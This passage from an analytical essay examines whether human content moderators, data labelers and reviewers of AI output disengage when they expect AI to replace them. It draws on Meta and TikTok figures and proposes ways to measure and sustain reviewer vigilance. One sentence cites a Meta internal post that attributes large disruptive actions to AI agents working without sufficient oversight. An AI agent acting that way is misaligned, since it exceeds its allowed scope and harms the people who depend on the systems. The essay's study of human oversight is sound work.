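If discouraged moderators were making many more mistakes, the platforms' reports might be expected to show it. Meta publishes its *precision*, the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to Social Media Today. By the end of June 2026, after AI had taken over much of the reviewing, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Wrongful removals did not become a larger share of all removals.

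However, Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that this figure combines decisions by software and people. Moderators could have become less accurate while the AI improved, with little change in the total. The figure also excludes missed violations, the errors a disengaged moderator is most likely to make.

Meta separately estimates the prevalence of violations by having people label samples of content. Prevalence stayed about the same in most categories in the first half of 2026. Violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to world events.

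But the estimate depends on how carefully people label the samples. In late 2025, the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, apparently without any change in what people posted. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the increase to improvements in reviewers' training and workflows, which changed how they labeled the samples.

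Conversely, if labelers lost interest and let violations in the samples pass, the platform would appear cleaner than it is. Meta also said in March 2026 that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Because the measurement method changed at about the same time as the workforce, steady figures are only weak evidence that moderation stayed as good as before.

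How a company presents its error rates could also affect what moderators believe. Meta said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. Since it removed less than 1% of all content, that is consistent with nearly one in ten Facebook removals being wrong. A moderator who hears only the 0.1% figure might conclude that there are almost no errors to catch, even though appeals reviewers spend their day on removals.

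Appeals are an imperfect measure of how often human reviewers make mistakes. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the European Union's Digital Services Act. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so the error rate among all decisions is probably much lower. The total also combines decisions by people and by AI.

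### The cuts at TikTok

In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). About 400 lost their jobs before Christmas, according to TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026).

The decline is larger across the European Union. TikTok had 6,354 moderators there in the first half of 2024 (Euronews, 2024). Two years later it had 3,738, a fall of 41% (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). Most of the cuts came before 2026, since TikTok added 64 moderators in the first half of that year.

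TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union over those six months, and Social Media Today reports that software removed 94.1% of them without human review. Moderators' motivation can't explain any mistakes among those automated removals. The remaining 6 million or so come to about 1,600 per moderator, or 13 per working day. These figures don't measure workload, because moderators also review posts that they leave up.

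TikTok's accuracy figures don't show whether its moderators made more errors after the layoffs began, because neither figure covers moderators alone. TikTok (2025) claimed 99.2% accuracy for its "moderation systems" in the first half of 2025, while Social Media Today gives 97.6% for automated decisions only in the second half. TikTok also seems to have changed what it counts, since it reported 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025 and nearly four times as many a year later.

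TikTok and the moderators it laid off disagree about why they lost their jobs. TikTok described the cuts as part of a reorganization and a shift toward technology including AI, while unions and campaigners accused it of trying to stop moderators from unionizing, according to The Independent. TikTok calls the moderators' legal claims baseless. If the remaining moderators work less carefully, the cause may be anger at how TikTok treated their colleagues rather than an expectation that AI will take over their work. In the field experiment by Heinz and colleagues, layoffs lowered the output of workers whose own jobs were not at risk.

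Lynda Ouazar, one of the former employees taking legal action, started as a moderator and then moved to quality control, checking the decisions of moderators at outside agencies. In a Sky News interview carried by Island FM, Ouazar describes "losing my motivation", along with flashbacks and trouble sleeping, after moving from rewarding work to some of the most extreme videos on the platform. The loss of motivation may therefore reflect distress rather than perceived redundancy. Distress is common enough in moderation that any study of moderators' motivation would have to measure it separately.

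In Workplace Journal's *TikTok hit with second lawsuit over union member redundancies* (2026), Ouazar describes having been "a top performer in my team". TikTok made 11 quality analysts redundant, all union members, and the claimants say it chose nonmembers for a new team. If other analysts believe that good work did not save these colleagues, the economic argument about dismissal predicts that they will make less effort, because they will no longer expect careful checking to protect their jobs. Nobody appears to have measured whether they did.

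### Too few moderators or less careful ones

Cutting moderators can let more harmful posts through even if the remaining moderators work as hard as before. Suppose software flags 10,000 posts for review and 1,000 of them are harmful. The table compares a full team with three ways moderation could get worse.

| Team | Posts read | Harmful posts caught | Share caught among posts read |
|---|---|---|---|
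| Full team, careful | 10,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Half the team, equally careful | 5,000 | 400 | 80% |
| Half the team, rushing to read everything | 10,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Full team, discouraged | 10,000 | 400 | 40% |

Users would see 600 harmful posts in each of the last three rows. An employer could recognize the second row because half the queue would be unread. The third and fourth are harder to tell apart, because a rushed moderator and a discouraged one may both spend little time on each post. When the queue is short, a rushed moderator should slow down and catch more, while a discouraged one would have no reason to.

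Understaffing or AI errors could explain most of what Meta's employees described in Harrison Dupré's article. They complained of missing colleagues, difficult cases that nobody was available to resolve, and software that misread posts. None of those quoted said that the remaining moderators had stopped caring. Morale may still have been low, since people are more likely to blame a shortage of staff than admit to careless work. But understaffing and AI errors are enough to cause the problems described, so the reports give no reason to add low motivation to the explanation.

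Lack of time and lack of motivation can also reinforce each other. A moderator with more posts than they can review may reasonably decide that careful work on any one post makes no difference. Hiring more staff would then restore both time and motivation, and the employer could not tell which had improved the work.

### Labelers who let AI do the work

Some labelers are reviewers who rate AI systems' answers so that a company can improve the systems. Their work poses an unusual problem for motivation because their success makes them less necessary. Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily, for example, read real ChatGPT conversations and critique the replies, checking among other things that the chatbot doesn't flatter users too much.

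*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026, 404 Media) reports that some OpenAI contractors were fired for using AI to do their work. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor said they had wanted "a little boost", found "no joy in the work" and did not feel they were contributing to society.

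The contractor's remark comes close to the collective effort model's condition that people must value the result. It also recalls the experiment in which people marked cells less accurately after hearing that the employer would discard their labels. But the contractor did not say that OpenAI ignored the ratings or that AI would take the job, so the remark does not exactly fit any of the three forms of perceived redundancy. Boredom could produce the same complaint. The contractor was also explaining a dismissal, and so had some reason to present the cheating as a response to bad work.

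On these projects, a second layer of reviewers checks the contractors' work and looks for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast completion. An internal document forbids these reviewers to use AI in their own reviews or to use AI-detection software, which it describes as unreliable. They also must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, because that would help people hide their AI use. Mercor, a company that employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that it removes anyone it finds using AI for a task.

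A labeler who asks a chatbot for an answer without telling the employer has in effect created a pre-annotated task. Labelers tend to adopt suggestions even when they receive them openly, as in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. Secret use is probably worse for quality, because someone who turns to AI to save effort is unlikely to put effort into checking its answer.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately pick the worst answer. The contractor gave sabotage as the motive and had felt guilty about doing this kind of work. Choosing randomly is a form of disengagement, but reliably picking the worst answer takes attention. Making the job more interesting would not win over a person who wants the model to fail.

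The same contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers. Kerr and Bruun's free riders reasoned the same way about their effort. Whether the contractor was right depends on how a company combines the ratings. Suppose three labelers compare two answers, the majority decides, and a careful labeler picks the better answer 80% of the time.

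| The three labelers | Majority picks the better answer |
|---|---|
| Three careful | 90% |
| Two careful, one choosing at random | 80% |
| Two careful, one always choosing the worse answer | 64% |
| One careful, two copying the same AI, which is right 80% of the time | 80% |

(The calculation assumes that labelers who work independently make independent mistakes.)

One labeler who answers at random cancels the benefit of having three, and one determined saboteur leaves the company worse off than if it had asked a single careful person. In the last row, the two copied answers always agree, so the careful labeler's check is redundant and can never change the result, though neither the labeler nor the company knows this.

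### How common cheating is

Cox's article doesn't show how many labelers behave this way. One contractor said that people use AI "all the time" and that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Some of these projects have more than 10,000 contractors. In a project of 10,000, "tons" could mean 100 people (1%) or 1,000 (10%).

Another contractor said that when someone posts an example in a chat channel and asks whether it is AI-generated, colleagues usually say yes. But people post only examples that already look suspicious, and their colleagues are guessing. Dismissals are no better a measure of cheating, because they exclude anyone who isn't caught and increase when a company checks more closely. Cox's articles also invite people who review prompts to get in touch, and those content with the job have little reason to do so.

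In the caption-writing experiment by Almog and colleagues, 10% of captions contained pasted text when the judge was human and 20% when the judge was an AI. These rates are only a rough guide because the task differs from moderation and labeling, but they cover everyone who took part, not just people who chose to talk.

Some labelers who expect to lose work to AI still see their contribution as indispensable for now. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a reporter who has worked for Meta says that if models were a vehicle, "humans would be the fuel behind the whole thing".

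### Meta employees who expected to train their replacements

The fear of replacement also spread among Meta's own staff. The Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (August 2026) describes Project OT, short for "Organisation Transformation", in which AI agents would do much of the daily work and smaller groups of employees would oversee them. Executives considered scenarios that cut many teams by as much as 60%. Meta confirmed the figure but said it applied only to certain teams, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*.

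On May 20, Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff. The night before, it had called off planning for a second round due in November. In the same week, it moved 7,000 people into AI roles.

Meta gave its American staff grounds for suspicion when it installed software on their computers to record keystrokes and mouse movements, so that AI agents could learn to use a computer as people do. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo by Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, describing a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it. Meta also assigned engineers to write programming problems as training data, and some found the work repetitive. It later paused the recording and let some of the engineers return to their old teams.

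The share of favorable answers in Meta's internal staff survey fell from 74% to 55%. Other internal figures show how the work changed from 2025 to 2026.

| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| New or upgraded features that reached users | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time spent responding to incidents | +70% |

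TechSpot describes several changes besides the fall in morale that could explain the rise in incidents. An internal post in April attributed disruptive actions, on a scale that people would be unlikely to attempt, to agents "without sufficient oversight". Transfers and layoffs had shrunk some engineering units by up to 30% by the end of May, and at least 11 units had reorganized into small "pods" by June. One person put in charge of a pod complained of having no manager training and no access to the usual tools.

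Incidents may also have risen because there was more code. If code changes rose to 3.2 times their earlier number and incidents to 1.4 times, there were about 56% fewer incidents per change. By that measure, the engineers and their agents had become more careful. The number of incidents per feature that reached users hardly changed. Both ratios are rough, since the count of code changes covers only internal platforms and infrastructure, and many of the changes may have been trivial. But they show that the 40% rise in incidents is not by itself evidence that people were checking less.

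The time spent on each incident rose by about 21%. Engineers may have worked more slowly because they were discouraged, because they had lost the colleagues who knew the system, or because they had to untangle code that nobody on the team had written.

The order of events doesn't show whether fear caused the faults either. Infrastructure teams warned about reliability as early as March. Reuters first reported that month that large layoffs might come, and alarm spread among the staff, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. The survey measured general sentiment across the company, and staff were unhappy about surveillance and reassignment as well as the threat to their jobs. It can't show whether the most fearful staff were the ones who let faults through.

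Meta could find out more from records it presumably already has. The fear affected the whole company, while staff losses varied between units. If incidents per code change rose as much in units that kept all their staff as in units that lost 30%, understaffing would be a less likely cause. Meta would still have to compare units that relied on agents to a similar extent, and check whether reviewers in the most worried units approved more of the changes that later failed.

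## How to measure whether reviewers have disengaged

An AI lab that runs its own review queue can plant errors in it and count how many its reviewers catch, so it doesn't have to rely on the kind of figures that Meta and TikTok publish. Airports and data labeling companies have planted errors this way for years, and their experience shows how to do it and how it can go wrong.

### Choosing errors to plant

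At many airports, *threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the machine immediately reveals whether the item was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image. An AI lab would need a similar safeguard to keep seeded bugs out of the product and seeded wrong labels out of the training data, even if a reviewer approves them.

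*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners with higher scores were also better at catching real prohibited items carried through the checkpoint in covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of catching the item. The screeners knew that the machine projected test images, so seeding does not have to be secret to be useful. But they caught a larger share of the projected images than of the real items. Seeded errors are therefore better for comparing groups or periods than for estimating how many natural errors reviewers miss.

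Some projected images are too easy. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought that about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Scores at the airport they studied also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had come to recognize the images. Eventually so many screeners scored near the top that it became much harder to tell them apart by their scores. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

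In data labeling, the equivalent of a projected gun is an item whose correct answer the employer already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these items should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. They tested realistic items and obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to pick the first option, on 90 people who compared pairs of AI answers. Passing the realistic items was the better sign that a person's other answers were accurate.

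Liu and colleagues use a *reward model*, an AI that predicts which answer people will prefer, to find items with clear answers. They select the pairs of answers the model is most confident about. This is an easy way to catch labelers who answer at random, but it would be a poor test of people who oversee AI. The items an AI is most confident about are often easy, and the method would rarely select cases in which the AI is confidently wrong, which are the kind reviewers are there to catch.

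A better source of seeded errors is a random sample of the AI's output that experts have examined slowly. The lab can reuse the errors they find, in roughly their natural proportions. Errors from user complaints are easier to collect, but someone has already noticed them, so they are probably easier to spot than most. To check that the seeded errors are realistic, the lab could mix them with natural ones and ask experts to pick out the fakes. Reviewers should also get all the information they normally see. For example, if an AI reviewer usually comments on code before a person reads it, the seeded bug should be one that the AI reviewer missed.

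### How seeding changes the work

Airports project fake threats onto the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags. Labeling projects often use a much larger share of test items. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) cites advice that test items should make up 10% to 20% of the data. A share that high would make errors far more common for someone reviewing a good AI. If the AI makes 50 errors in 10,000 items, adding 100 seeded errors triples the number of errors in the queue, and adding 1,000 multiplies it by 21. That would weaken the low-prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss rare targets, so heavy seeding could make a disengaged team look attentive.

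Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, measured this effect with students who searched displays of letters for a T or an O. In an experiment with 81 people, adding 50 displays with known targets to 150 ordinary ones raised detection of the ordinary targets from 69% to 74% without increasing false alarms. Most of the gain was for whichever letter appeared more often in the added displays. In another experiment, the added displays never contained one of the letters, and people became no better at finding it. Eye tracking suggested that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often.

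A lab that seeds only wrong dates could therefore end up with reviewers who are excellent at spotting wrong dates. Their scores would rise while they went on missing invented quotations. To guard against this, the lab could hold back some types of error and use them only in occasional unannounced tests, much as airports use covert tests. It should also seed at the same rate in every group and period it compares, so that the effect of seeding is about the same in each. (Even the ordinary displays contained a target 20% of the time, so the effect may be larger or smaller when real errors are much rarer.)

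Feedback also changes behavior. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that it can increase motivation, and that screeners would otherwise get little feedback because real threats are rare. Becker and colleagues found that known targets helped even without feedback, though people who received feedback did better overall. But Buser and colleagues point out that with immediate feedback, screeners who meet threats only as tests may assume a bag is safe once the machine reports that it contained no test. A reviewer could drop a valid objection for the same reason. Withholding feedback from everyone until the end of the measurement would be safer.

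Reviewers may learn to recognize the seeded errors. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can identify test items collectively and then pay more attention to those. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), this can happen when workers keep seeing the same small pool of test items. It also cites a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of test items should equal the square root of the number of items a worker labels. Someone who labels 400 items would get 20 test items (5%), and someone who labels 10,000 would get 100 (1%).

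A pass mark can distort the results too. Liu and colleagues model labelers who earn a bonus for scoring above a pass mark. More test items make the score more precise, so a labeler can safely aim just above the mark and save effort. If effort were fixed, the role of chance in who passes would shrink exponentially with the number of test items *n*, but because labelers adjust their effort, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). Scores would then reflect the pass mark more than how hard people would otherwise work, so a lab that wants to measure engagement should not announce one.

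### How many errors a comparison needs

Suppose the lab wants to find out whether some change lowers the detection rate from 80% to 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290 seeded errors.

This figure assumes that results are independent, as they would be if 290 different people each saw one error. But each reviewer sees many errors, and a careful reviewer will tend to catch most of them. The *intraclass correlation* measures how strongly results depend on who the reviewer is. It is 0 if everyone is equally likely to catch an error, and 1 if each person catches either all of them or none. With *m* seeded errors per reviewer and an intraclass correlation of *ρ*, the lab must multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. For 20 errors per reviewer and a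 correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9.

| Seeded errors per reviewer | Errors needed per group | Reviewers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 410 | 81 |
| 10 | about 550 | 55 |
| 20 | about 840 | 42 |
| 50 | about 1,710 | 34 |
| 100 | about 3,170 | 32 |

Giving each reviewer 100 errors instead of 20 would reduce the number of reviewers needed per group by only ten, and it would change the job much more. Recruiting more reviewers is usually better.

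The correlation of 0.1 may be too high. At the airport, about 100 tests per person were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between screeners and the rest was chance. That implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.02, which would reduce the requirement to about 400 seeded errors, or 20 reviewers per group. But airports select, train and certify screeners, which probably makes them more alike than most reviewers. The correlation would be much higher in a team where only a few people have given up.

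The lab can further reduce the number of reviewers it needs by testing everyone before the change as well as after it. If each reviewer sees 20 seeded errors beforehand, and the correlation between the same reviewer's results on any two errors is 0.1, adjusting for these first scores would cut the number of reviewers needed roughly in half, provided that the reviewers who are more careful than others before the change tend to remain so.

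Twenty seeded errors are far too few for judging one reviewer. Someone who catches 80% in the long run could easily catch from 12 to 19 of them. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, and reaching it took an average of 214 tests per screener. At 20 seeded errors a month, that many tests would take almost 11 months.

### Failing to notice or declining to object

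The false alarm rate helps show whether reviewers have lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion. Suppose a reviewer's results change as follows after the company announces a new AI system. Here, *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (*H*) | 70% | 50% |
| False alarm rate (*F*) | 10% | 4% |
| *z*(*H*) | 0.524 | 0 |
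| *z*(*F*) | −1.282 | −1.751 |
| Sensitivity, *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Criterion, −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] | 0.38 | 0.88 |

Sensitivity has hardly changed, but the criterion has more than doubled, so by this calculation the reviewer has mainly become less willing to object. More training in spotting errors would probably help little. The lab should instead find out why the reviewer is less willing. Supervisors might be overturning objections, or the reason might be that the new system makes so few errors.

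However, these formulas assume that the evidence of error varies as much among flawed items as among correct ones. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that this is wrong for airport X-rays, perhaps because some weapons are much harder to see than others. When they asked 31 screeners to flag bags more readily, the usual measure of sensitivity fell, although it is supposed to stay the same when only the criterion moves. They recommend also calculating

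√(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*H*) − *s* × *z*(*F*)],

where *s* is the spread of the evidence among harmless bags divided by the spread among bags with a threat. In a second experiment with 124 screeners, *s* was about 0.5. With that value, the sensitivity of the reviewer in the example falls from 1.47 to 1.11. The reviewer would then have become worse at telling errors from correct items as well as less willing to object.

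An AI's mistakes may not vary in the same way as weapons in bags, so the lab can estimate *s* for its own task by asking reviewers to rate a sample of items on a scale from "certainly correct" to "certainly wrong". The lab can then treat each point on the scale as a possible cutoff for objecting, and estimate *s* from the detection and false alarm rates at the different cutoffs.

The ratings can also show when reviewers notice a problem but don't intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats detecting a problem and being willing and able to intervene as separate requirements for human oversight. A reviewer who privately rates an item "probably wrong" and then approves it has met only the first requirement. If a lab found many such cases, it would have good reason to suspect that reviewers think their objections are ignored.

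False alarms also help to identify reviewers who skip items. A reviewer who approves two in seven items unread, and treats the rest as before, would also catch 50% of errors but would wrongly flag about 7% of correct items instead of 4%. Telling 7% from 4% takes about 830 correct items per group, or more once the lab allows for differences between reviewers. Getting enough items is seldom a problem, because most items are correct and experts need to examine only the flagged ones.

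### Counting how often reviewers overrule the AI

Many employers will want a cheaper measure than seeded errors. The most obvious is the *override rate*, the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers reject or change. This rate depends on the AI as well as the reviewer, so a rate close to zero doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct items. The override rate is 5.9%. If a better AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the rate drops to 3.6% even though the reviewer is as careful as before.

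Reviewers may also change their behavior if they know that someone is measuring it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) tested this with 450 American freelancers experienced in data work. Each freelancer sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "clock". After making a first choice, they saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and they could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. A human resources specialist would then score everyone's work, and 30% of the freelancers would get a second job at double the pay.

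The specialist saw how many of each freelancer's final answers were correct and, for some freelancers, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

| | Specialist saw accuracy only | Specialist also saw switching |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

People whose switching was visible relied less on the AI and made more mistakes. They didn't become better at choosing when to overrule it. In a simulation, Almog randomly reversed 14% of the switches made by people whose switching wasn't visible, and their accuracy fell almost to the level of those whose switching was.

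The freelancers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the AI-assisted task. Almog told some of them that the specialist had already heard about their strong track record, but this made no difference. They seem to have worried about appearing unsure of themselves. When they could choose a compliment for their public profile, 26% of those who had heard that the profile would also show whether they used the AI more than average chose one about confidence in their own judgment, compared with 12% of the others. The worry was reasonable, since returning freelancers who rated each other's records penalized three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer.

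A lab that announced it was watching override rates could therefore see them rise and mistake its reviewers' reluctance to agree with the AI for greater vigilance. In this task, that reluctance was harmful because the AI was far better than the people, who got 55% of their first choices right. The same pressure might help where reviewers are better than the AI at catching its mistakes. The experiment does not show how people react to having their accuracy tracked, because the specialist saw everyone's accuracy.

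### Other cheap signals

Time spent on each item is just as easy to record, but it is an unreliable guide to accuracy. Almog's freelancers took about two seconds longer over their first choice when their switching was visible, without choosing more accurately. English breast screeners sped up during long sessions without missing more cancers. The circuit-board inspectors showed that a search can look thorough even when the person isn't paying attention. Time is most useful for showing that a reviewer can't have read an item. Nobody can read a 600-word answer in three seconds, so many approvals that fast are good evidence of skipping.

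A more informative measure is how often reviewers agree with the AI when it is wrong. But it can't distinguish a reviewer who didn't look from one who looked and deferred to the AI, as some of the radiologists in Milan did. To tell these apart, the lab could show the same seeded errors to some reviewers with the AI's verdict and to others without it. If people miss an error only when they see the verdict, the verdict is misleading them. If they miss it either way, they may lack the skill or motivation to find it.

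The lab could also have a second person review a random sample without seeing the first reviewer's verdict or the AI's. In Cymek's experiments, people who worked blind did not noticeably reduce their effort. A great advantage of this approach is that it uses natural errors, but these may be scarce. If the AI errs on 1% of items, finding 290 errors would mean reviewing at least 29,000 items a second time.

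Two reviewers can also miss the same errors, so comparing their findings can overestimate how many each one catches. The share of the second reviewer's errors that the first also caught is a good estimate of the first reviewer's detection rate only if all errors are equally hard to find. Suppose that half the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 25%. Each reviewer's true detection rate is 60%, but the estimate would be about 80%, because the errors that the second reviewer finds are mostly easy ones. Slow expert review of a smaller sample would give a more accurate estimate.

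Asking reviewers how carefully they check is the easiest method and probably the least trustworthy. They may not want to admit that they skip items and, like the confident programmers in the coding experiment, they may not know what they miss. Still, self-reports can help explain a fall that the lab has measured another way. Cymek compared people's reported effort with what they did, because the remedy depends on whether they know they are easing off. People who don't realize it may only need to be told, but people who have decided to do less have reasons that the employer needs to understand.

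### Testing the belief itself

Seeded errors can show that detection has fallen, but not that perceived redundancy is the cause. To test the cause, the lab has to randomly vary what reviewers believe about their redundancy while keeping the items, the error rate, the workload and the AI's verdicts the same. Each form of the belief needs its own experiment and question.

| Belief | What the lab could vary | What it could ask |
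|---|---|---|
| The check adds nothing | One group learns the AI's accuracy on all items, the other its accuracy on the hardest tenth | "Of the next 100 items, how many will the AI get wrong?" |
| The work is ignored | One group's verdicts decide what happens to the items, the other's are only recorded | "If you object to ten items, how many objections will change the result?" |
| Fear of replacement | One group gets a guarantee of work for a year, the other gets no new information | "How likely is it that you will still have this job in a year?" |

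Everything the lab tells reviewers in these experiments can be true. For example, the same AI might be 98% accurate overall and 85% accurate on the hardest items. Hearing the 85% figure could also lead reviewers to concentrate on hard items, so the lab should check whether their detection of easy errors changes.

In the second experiment, both groups can review the same live items at the same time, so the lab can truthfully say that only one group's verdicts count. It should also tell both groups that it will score their accuracy, to avoid the ambiguity in Chandler and Kapelner's message about discarded labels.

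Reviewers' belief that AI will replace them is the hardest to change ethically. Telling randomly chosen people that AI will take their jobs would be cruel, and dishonest if it weren't true. Guaranteeing work avoids this, but people might then work harder out of gratitude, or less hard because they can no longer lose the job. Almog's experiment suggests another option for short contracts. It fixed the share of freelancers who would be rehired, partly so that they wouldn't worry about helping the AI replace them. A lab could fix the number of future contracts for one group and let the number for another group depend on how much of the work the AI can take over. It would have to keep to both arrangements.

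The lab should ask the question in the table soon after giving the information, then measure detection and false alarms over the following weeks. If detection changes and the answers don't, something other than the belief is probably responsible. The question could itself make people think about being redundant, so the lab should ask only a random half of each group at first and the rest at the end.

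If both belief and detection change, dividing the change in detection by the change in belief gives an estimate of how much detection falls for each point of belief. As with the Keio survey's estimates, this is valid only if the information affects detection through the belief alone. That assumption would fail if reviewers worked harder out of gratitude for a job guarantee.

Information often changes beliefs only slightly, so the experiment needs many more reviewers. If only half the reviewers believe what they hear, a 10-point fall among those who do becomes a 5-point fall across the group. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 independent results per group, compared with 290 for a fall from 80% to 70%. With 20 seeded errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1 between the same reviewer's results, each group needs 158 reviewers, or perhaps 83 if the lab tests everyone beforehand.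 Reviewers also talk to each other, so the lab may have to assign whole teams to one version or the other to keep the information from spreading between groups. That would raise the numbers further.

A small lab may not have 160 reviewers, let alone 320. It could run the experiment jointly with other labs, or settle for detecting only a large effect and publish the range of effects that its results can't rule out.

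### Consent and privacy

Reviewers should know that the queue contains seeded errors, roughly how many, and who will see the results. The lab needs to hide only which items contain the seeded errors. An experiment on reviewers' beliefs needs more safeguards, because employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer. An independent ethics board could approve the plan, and reviewers should be able to withdraw their data without their manager finding out. Afterwards, the lab should explain what it varied and why.

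In Almog's experiment, the university's ethics board worried that showing freelancers' use of AI on their public profiles could harm them. Almog therefore asked the people affected whether they wanted it included, and promised to leave it out for everyone if anyone objected. About 30% objected, so it never appeared. One person withdrew their data after learning the purpose of the study.

Answers about redundancy are at least as sensitive. A reviewer who admits that the check seems pointless has given the employer an argument for cutting the job, and one who expects to be replaced may be looking for other work. Reviewers who suspect that their manager will read their answers are likely to say that their work is useful and their jobs are secure, whatever they believe. An outside researcher could instead hold the individual answers and scores, link them with a code, and give the lab results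 only for groups large enough that no one can be identified.

A seeded error taken from a real ChatGPT conversation, medical scan or deleted post may also identify someone who never agreed to its use in a test, so the lab should remove personal details or invent the material. Content moderators already see enough violent and sexual material, so the lab should test them with scams or spam where those would do.

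## How to design review so that people keep checking

An employer whose reviewers are missing more errors can change what they see, which items they get, how they are paid and what they hear about their work. Researchers have tested the first two changes much more than the others. They mostly measured accuracy, and a design that improves accuracy may not make reviewers feel more needed.

### Hiding the AI's verdict

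The simplest change is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Then they can't copy the AI's verdict or take a missing warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. The employer also gets a record of what each person thought unaided. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this practice, which they call pre-commitment, for people who oversee AI agents.

Cymek's blinded inspectors searched about as thoroughly as people working alone. But blinding can stop helping once reviewers see the AI's answer. In the Milan experiment, radiologists who had already given a correct rating switched to the AI's wrong one 34% of the time. An employer who wants an independent check should therefore keep the reviewer's first answer and send disagreements with the AI to another person.

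The main drawback is that review takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole task. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that keep them from relying on AI too much. In programming, a company can only partly hide the AI's output, since the code under review is the AI's work. It can still hide an AI reviewer's comments and the coding agent's account of what it did.

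Hiding the verdict also withholds good advice. How much this matters depends on the case, and one experiment measured it.

### Sending people only the cases where they help

In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Americans recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and some saw an assessment by GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024. The AI gave each statement a probability of being true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% were true.

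Their method for dividing the work needs only one curve, *V*(*x*). This is the share of statements people judge correctly when they see that the AI puts the probability of truth at *x*. If the AI decided alone, it would be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). The employer should leave a statement to a person if

*V*(*x*) ≥ max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

and let the AI decide otherwise. Three points on the curve show how this works.

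| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy if the AI decides | Accuracy if a person sees the probability and decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

An employer can also use the curve to decide how much to tell people. If it is convex (bends upward, like a bowl), people do better on average with the exact probability than with a vaguer message. The employer can estimate the curve once and then predict the results of many designs without trying each one. These predictions assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the AI words it or on whether the cases that are easy for the AI are also easy for people.

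In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They did better than the AI when it put the probability between 33% and 69%, and worse when it was more confident. In the second stage, 2,000 other people tried five designs.

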